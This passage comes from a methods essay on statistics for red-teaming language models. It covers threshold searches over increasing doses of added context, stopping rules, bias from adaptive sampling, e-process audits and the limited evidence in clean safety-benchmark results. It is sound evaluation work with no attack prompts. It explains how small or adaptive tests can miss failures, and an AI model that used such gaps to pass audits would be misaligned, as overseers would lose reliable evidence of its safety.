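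The table shows how the two-in-a-row rule behaves in the long run on six such curves. The rule moves up after two safe runs and down after any failure. The first curve is the one from the constructed example.

| Curve | Failure rates at levels 1 to 8 (%) | True 30% threshold | Busiest level (share of trials) | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1, 3, 7, 16, 30, 50, 70, 85 | 5 | 5 (36%) | 4.8 |
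| Jump | 5 up to level 5, then 95 | between 5 and 6 | 5 (62%) | 5.2 |
| Shallow | 16, 19, 22, 26, 30, 34, 39, 44 | 5 | 5 (20%) | 4.7 |
| Flat | 20 at every level | none | 8 (44%) | 6.8 |
| Rise and fall | 5, 15, 30, 50, 50, 30, 15, 5 | 3 and 6 | 8 (34%) | 4.9 |
| Too low | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18 | none on the ladder | 8 (63%) | 7.5 |

A team that reports the average level would do well on the first three curves and badly on the others. On the rise-and-fall curve, the average is 4.9, almost the same as on the expected curve, but the failure rate there is 50%. On the flat curve, the team would report a threshold of 6.8 for a model that has none.

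In the rehearsal, level 8 gets 6% of trials or fewer on the first three curves and at least 34% on the last three. The team could decide in advance that if more than a quarter of its trials are at level 8, it will report no threshold and look at the failure rates level by level. It would still have to simulate runs of 30 trials, in which luck and the starting dose matter more. On the rise-and-fall curve, a short search that starts at level 1 may never get past the peak.

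No design can locate the threshold precisely on the shallow curve with 30 trials. Even with a known slope and all 30 trials at level 5, the standard error is about two levels, and the estimate is within one level of the truth only 38% of the time. But one level changes the failure rate by only about four percentage points there, so a team that cares mainly about the failure rate may be able to accept the error.

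The precision of the comparison depends on the number of simulated runs. If a design is right in half of 1,000 runs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a two-point difference between designs could easily be chance. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.5 points. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the body that coordinates drug-testing standards internationally, suggests that 100,000 runs or more may be needed to estimate a false-positive rate. It also recommends including a familiar benchmark design in every comparison and reporting the spread of results as well as their average. The spread can be large because designs that always choose the best-looking dose tend to settle on one dose early, so a few early results can determine which dose most of the trials test.

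### Setting the prior and the reserve

Wheeler and colleagues advise adjusting the prior and simulating again until the design behaves acceptably on all the curves. Even then, a design with good simulated averages can make strange individual decisions. To find these, the team can list the dose that the design would choose after every possible set of results in the next few groups of trials, which cancer researchers call dose transition pathways. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial where such a list would have helped. After three patients had no severe reaction to the lowest of five doses, the model recommended the highest dose for the next group. The investigators overruled it and chose the middle dose. A red team may accept such a jump, but it should know beforehand that three safe runs at level 1 can cause one.

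The reserve is a set of trials that the team holds back until the search has selected a level, then runs at that level. Because the team fixes their number and level before seeing any of their results, their failure rate is unbiased. In the constructed example, the team might search with 20 trials and keep ten. If the search wrongly selects level 7, where the failure rate is 70%, the reserve will produce six or more failures 85% of the time. At level 5 this would happen only 5% of the time. Ten trials can't reliably detect an error of one level, and three failures in ten are compatible with any rate from 7% to 65%. But the reserve trials also go into the final curve fit, so holding them back loses little information if the search has come close to the threshold.

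### Stopping rules and the fault each invites

A fixed budget is the simplest stopping rule, but the team is tempted to extend the test when the result is disappointing. Suppose the true failure rate at level 5 is 30%, and a team hopes to report a lower observed rate. With ten trials, it has a 38% chance of doing so. If it runs ten more whenever the first ten don't give a lower rate, and then calculates the rate from all 20, the chance rises to 52%.

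Alternatively, the team can stop when the interval for the threshold is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends precision-based stopping for language-model evaluations that aim to describe performance rather than test a hypothesis. In a threshold search, the interval's width also depends on the assumed curve. Thirty trials at level 6 give a standard error of 0.43 levels if the slope is 0.847, but a team that wrongly assumes twice that slope will calculate 0.21 from the same results and may stop far too early. With the right slope, a 30-trial search will never meet a demanding limit on the width.

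Many cancer trials stop when the choice of dose is stable, for example after a set number of consecutive patients at one dose. *Challenges in implementing model-based phase I designs* describes how the designers of CHARIOT, a cancer trial, compared limits of six, eight and ten patients against no early stopping, using 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. A low limit often stops a search at the wrong level. Under BOIN, the interval design described earlier, a search that tests in groups of three stays at its current level for a second group if exactly one trial in the first group fails. This happens 33% of the time at level 4, 44% at level 5 and 38% at level 6, so six consecutive trials at one level are weak evidence that the level is right.

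A choice can also be stable while the failure rate is still very uncertain. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of the drug rViscumin that would stop once the next five patients had more than a 90% chance of receiving the same dose. It ended after 37 patients. The target rate of severe reactions was 20%, and the estimated rate at the chosen dose was 16%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 44%.

The last common rule ends the search when the threshold appears to be off the ladder. Investigators may stop, for example, when there is a 90% probability that the failure rate is above the target at every dose. With a flat prior on the failure rate at level 1, a failure in the first trial there gives a 91% probability that the rate exceeds 30%. The search would then end after one trial, which would happen 10% of the time even if the true rate were 10%. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of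 trials. At the other end of the ladder, six safe runs at level 8 give a 92% probability that the rate there is below 30%. A faulty test can produce the same result, so before stopping the team should check that the intended inputs reached the model.

### What adaptive doses do to the estimates

A team can still fit a curve by maximum likelihood after an adaptive search, as with the up-and-down rules, but raw failure rates are less trustworthy. In an adaptive search, the number of trials at a dose depends on the results there, so the failures don't follow the ordinary binomial distribution. Flournoy and Oron (2018), in *Statistical Implications of Informative Dose Allocation in Binary Regression*, give the exact bias. If a dose has true failure rate $p$, and the search runs $N$ trials there and sees $T$ failures, then

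$$E\!\left[\frac{T}{N}\right] = p - \frac{\text{Cov}(T/N,\,N)}{E[N]}$$

The covariance is zero if the team fixes $N$ in advance, but usually not in an adaptive search. Suppose a search runs three trials at level 4 and leaves that level for good if none fails, but otherwise runs three more. It then never corrects a misleadingly clean start, so the average observed failure rate is 10.8%, while the true rate is 15.5%. At level 6, suppose the search leaves for good after two or three failures in the first three trials and otherwise runs three more. The average observed rate is then 56%, while the true rate is 50%.

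Adaptive searches often make observed rates too low below the target and too high above it, so the curve looks steeper than it is. This bias shrinks at a given level as the expected number of trials there grows. Fitting a curve doesn't fully remove the problem. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby, 2022) shows that the usual estimates are reliable in large samples but biased in small ones, especially for the slope. A team with 30 trials can therefore report its threshold estimate with more confidence than its slope, and should not present the observed rate from two or three trials at a level as that level's failure rate.

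Bayesian estimates have an advantage if the team stops early. *Knowing When to Stop* cites the stopping rule principle, by which the posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood, not on why the team stopped. This holds only if the statistical model is right. The paper warns that adaptive selection of test items, or a change in the AI model during the evaluation, can undermine its stopping decisions. The analysis of a threshold search therefore has to include the dose of each trial.

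Ordinary significance tests don't protect against false positives from repeated testing. In large samples, a team that tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches will find a false effect about 19% of the time. Zhou and colleagues point out that a team that tests after every new result and never gives up is certain to find one eventually.

### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

Zhou and colleagues replace the p-value with an e-process, a running score that starts at 1. If the hypothesis under test is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can check the score after every trial and stop when it reaches 20.

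The audit tests two null hypotheses. The model's null is that the system meets a minimum pass rate in every subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of the inputs. Rejecting it means the system has a failure mode. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a budget of $m$ observations and keep choosing failing subgroups from then on. Rejecting it means only that the system has passed this particular audit.

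The score for the model's null works like the winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the null is a pass rate of at least 90%, and the auditor bets that the rate is really 70%. Each result multiplies the score by its probability under the bet divided by its probability at the limit of the null:

$$\text{failure: } \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 3, \qquad \text{pass: } \frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.78$$

If the pass rate is 90%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0.78 \approx 1$, so the auditor expects to break even. If the pass rate is higher, the auditor expects to lose. The invented results below contain four failures and five passes.

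| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Score | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 23.1 |

The score passes 20 at the ninth trial, and the auditor rejects the claim of a 90% pass rate. Failures on the first three trials would have given a score of 27 and ended the test there.

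The score grows faster the further the system falls short of the standard. It takes roughly 20 trials to reach 20 if the true pass rate is 70%, about seven if it is 50%, and about 160 if it is 80%. Between 81% and 90%, the system fails the standard but the score tends to shrink, because such a rate is closer to the null than to the auditor's bet. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the bet from earlier results. They also spread the stake over many possible starting times, so that an auditor who is slow to find the weak spot doesn't lose the whole stake before finding it.

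The same score can support a one-sided claim about a threshold. If failures rise with dose, a failure rate of at most 10% at level 5 means a rate of at most 10% at every lower level, so a team can multiply together the results of all its trials at levels 1 to 5, however it chose the doses. If the score reaches 20, the team can conclude that the 10% threshold is below level 5, with a 5% risk of error and no further assumption about the shape of the curve. In the constructed example, this takes about 20 trials at level 5, or two-thirds of the budget, and trials at the lowest levels would usually reduce the score. The method is therefore better for defending one limit than for locating the threshold.

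### How few observations were enough

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. They repeated each audit 100 times, with at most 250 observations. An auditor that knew the weak subgroup could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. Adaptive auditors had to find the weakness first, but still did much better than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance, which often missed the weakness and passed the faulty system. Each pass was formally correct because it concerned only its own audit, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that the system was robust.

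The second experiment audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's output agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, ranging from 58% to 100% by category. The adaptive auditor received only numerical representations of the queries, yet it learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency.

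Passing an audit certifies that a system has no failure mode only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup. Even then, the equivalence Zhou and colleagues prove holds only as the budget $m$ grows without limit. They also prove that before observation $m$, no valid test of the auditor's null can have more power than its false-alarm rate. From observation $m$ on, even the boldest bet, a pass rate of 100%, multiplies the score by only $1/0.9$ per pass. The auditor then needs 29 passes in a row to clear a 90% standard, so a budget of 30 leaves almost nothing for the search. If the auditor also writes the test cases, a pass applies only to the kinds of cases it wrote.

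*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes for a different quantity, the average risk over a population of inputs. It selects informative samples and gives intervals that remain valid as results arrive, but these intervals don't locate a threshold either. The method also requires the model to be fixed before the evaluators draw the pool of test inputs.

### When nothing fails

Thirty safe runs at one dose don't show that the failure rate there is zero. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which $n$ safe runs in a row would have only a 5% chance:

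$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 30 trials this gives the 9.5% mentioned earlier. It falls to 3.0% for 100 trials and 1.0% for 300.

The bound is much weaker at the higher levels if the runs are spread over the ladder. If failures rise with dose, safe runs at one level also count as evidence about lower levels, but not about higher ones. When all 30 runs of the even spread are safe, the bound is 9.5% at level 1, where all 30 count, 18% at level 5, where 15 count, and 63% at level 8, where only three count. An adaptive search gives a tighter bound at the top because it climbs after safe runs. If every run is safe, the two-in-a-row rule, starting at level 6, would run two trials there, two at level 7 and 26 at level 8, for a bound of 11% at level 8.

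Repeated runs of one prompt also carry less information than runs of different prompts. Kaur recommends the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With ten prompts run three times each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 trials carry about as much information as 15 independent trials. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends using a model of the correlation for the interval itself.

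### How far a clean result can move belief

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, elevated risk and acceptable risk, within a given budget. For a clean result on $n$ independent trials, with a failure rate of $p_u$ under elevated risk and $p_s$ under acceptable risk, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

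If the two rates are 30% and 15%, thirty safe runs favour acceptable risk by about 340 to 1. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the same runs favour it by only 1.16 to 1. A clean result from a small test can therefore be strong evidence about frequent failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 safe runs when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 4,602 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

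Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure in a test of 520 prompts, as evidence about a claim that the risk has halved. The clean result is stronger evidence if the elevated rate is above about 0.13%, and the single failure is stronger below that. This goes against the view that passing a safety benchmark never means much.

Kaur audited eight existing evaluation suites, each with between 250 and 2,100 prompts, to see what conclusions they could support. If the true harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harm by luck below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. At a rate of 0.1%, it needs about 2,995, which is more than any of them has. The suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between an old model and a new one, and reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

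The audit is a calculation from the number of prompts and assumed harm rates, so it doesn't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things; XSTest, for example, tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. The calculation assumes independent trials, but Kaur notes that many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, which makes the true results worse than the audit calculates.

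A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can also raise the ceiling, as a larger sample does. If a test would make 90% of unsafe models fail but only 10% of safe ones, one clean result multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If it would also make 85% of safe models fail, the odds rise only 1.5-fold. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. For a threshold search, the control could be an older model known to fail at high doses. If the control also stays safe at every dose, the test is probably too weak to provide much evidence about the new model.

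### What the report has to state

Readers can't interpret a threshold without knowing the conditions under which the team measured it. The table lists what a reader needs, with invented entries for the constructed example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Dose scale | Added context, doubling from 1,000 tokens at level 1 to 128,000 at level 8 |
| Target rate | 30% of single runs, with no allowance for a baseline |
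| Prompts | A new prompt for each trial, drawn at random from a fixed list of 200 |
| Design and stopping rule | Psi-marginal, with its prior; 30 trials; no departures from the plan |
| Estimate and interval | 18,000 tokens; 95% interval from 8,000 to 45,000 |
| Results | Dose and outcome of every trial, in order, including repeated runs |
| Judge error | One reader who did not know the dose; a second reader agreed on 29 of 30 |
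| Elicitation effort | Two testers for three days; an older model failed in nine of ten runs at level 8 |
| Model version | Dated version, system prompt, temperature, known filters and test dates |

The target failure rate has to be defined for a single run because retries raise the rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming, recommends reporting judge error rates separately by model and by attack method, since a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's responses can make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety.

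A record of every trial also lets readers see the effect of later changes in scoring. In the rViscumin trial, the safety committee met after the 26th patient and reclassified the 11th patient's reaction, which had gone away within a day, from severe to not severe. This lowered the estimated risk, and the next patient received a higher dose. The decision may have been reasonable, but without the record nobody could tell how much it changed the final estimate.

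Ambiguity about what counts as a trial can make a result impossible to interpret. Kaur cites the report Anthropic published with Claude 2. Of 328 harmful prompts, four produced a response that evaluators judged worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. They can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one measure with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials.
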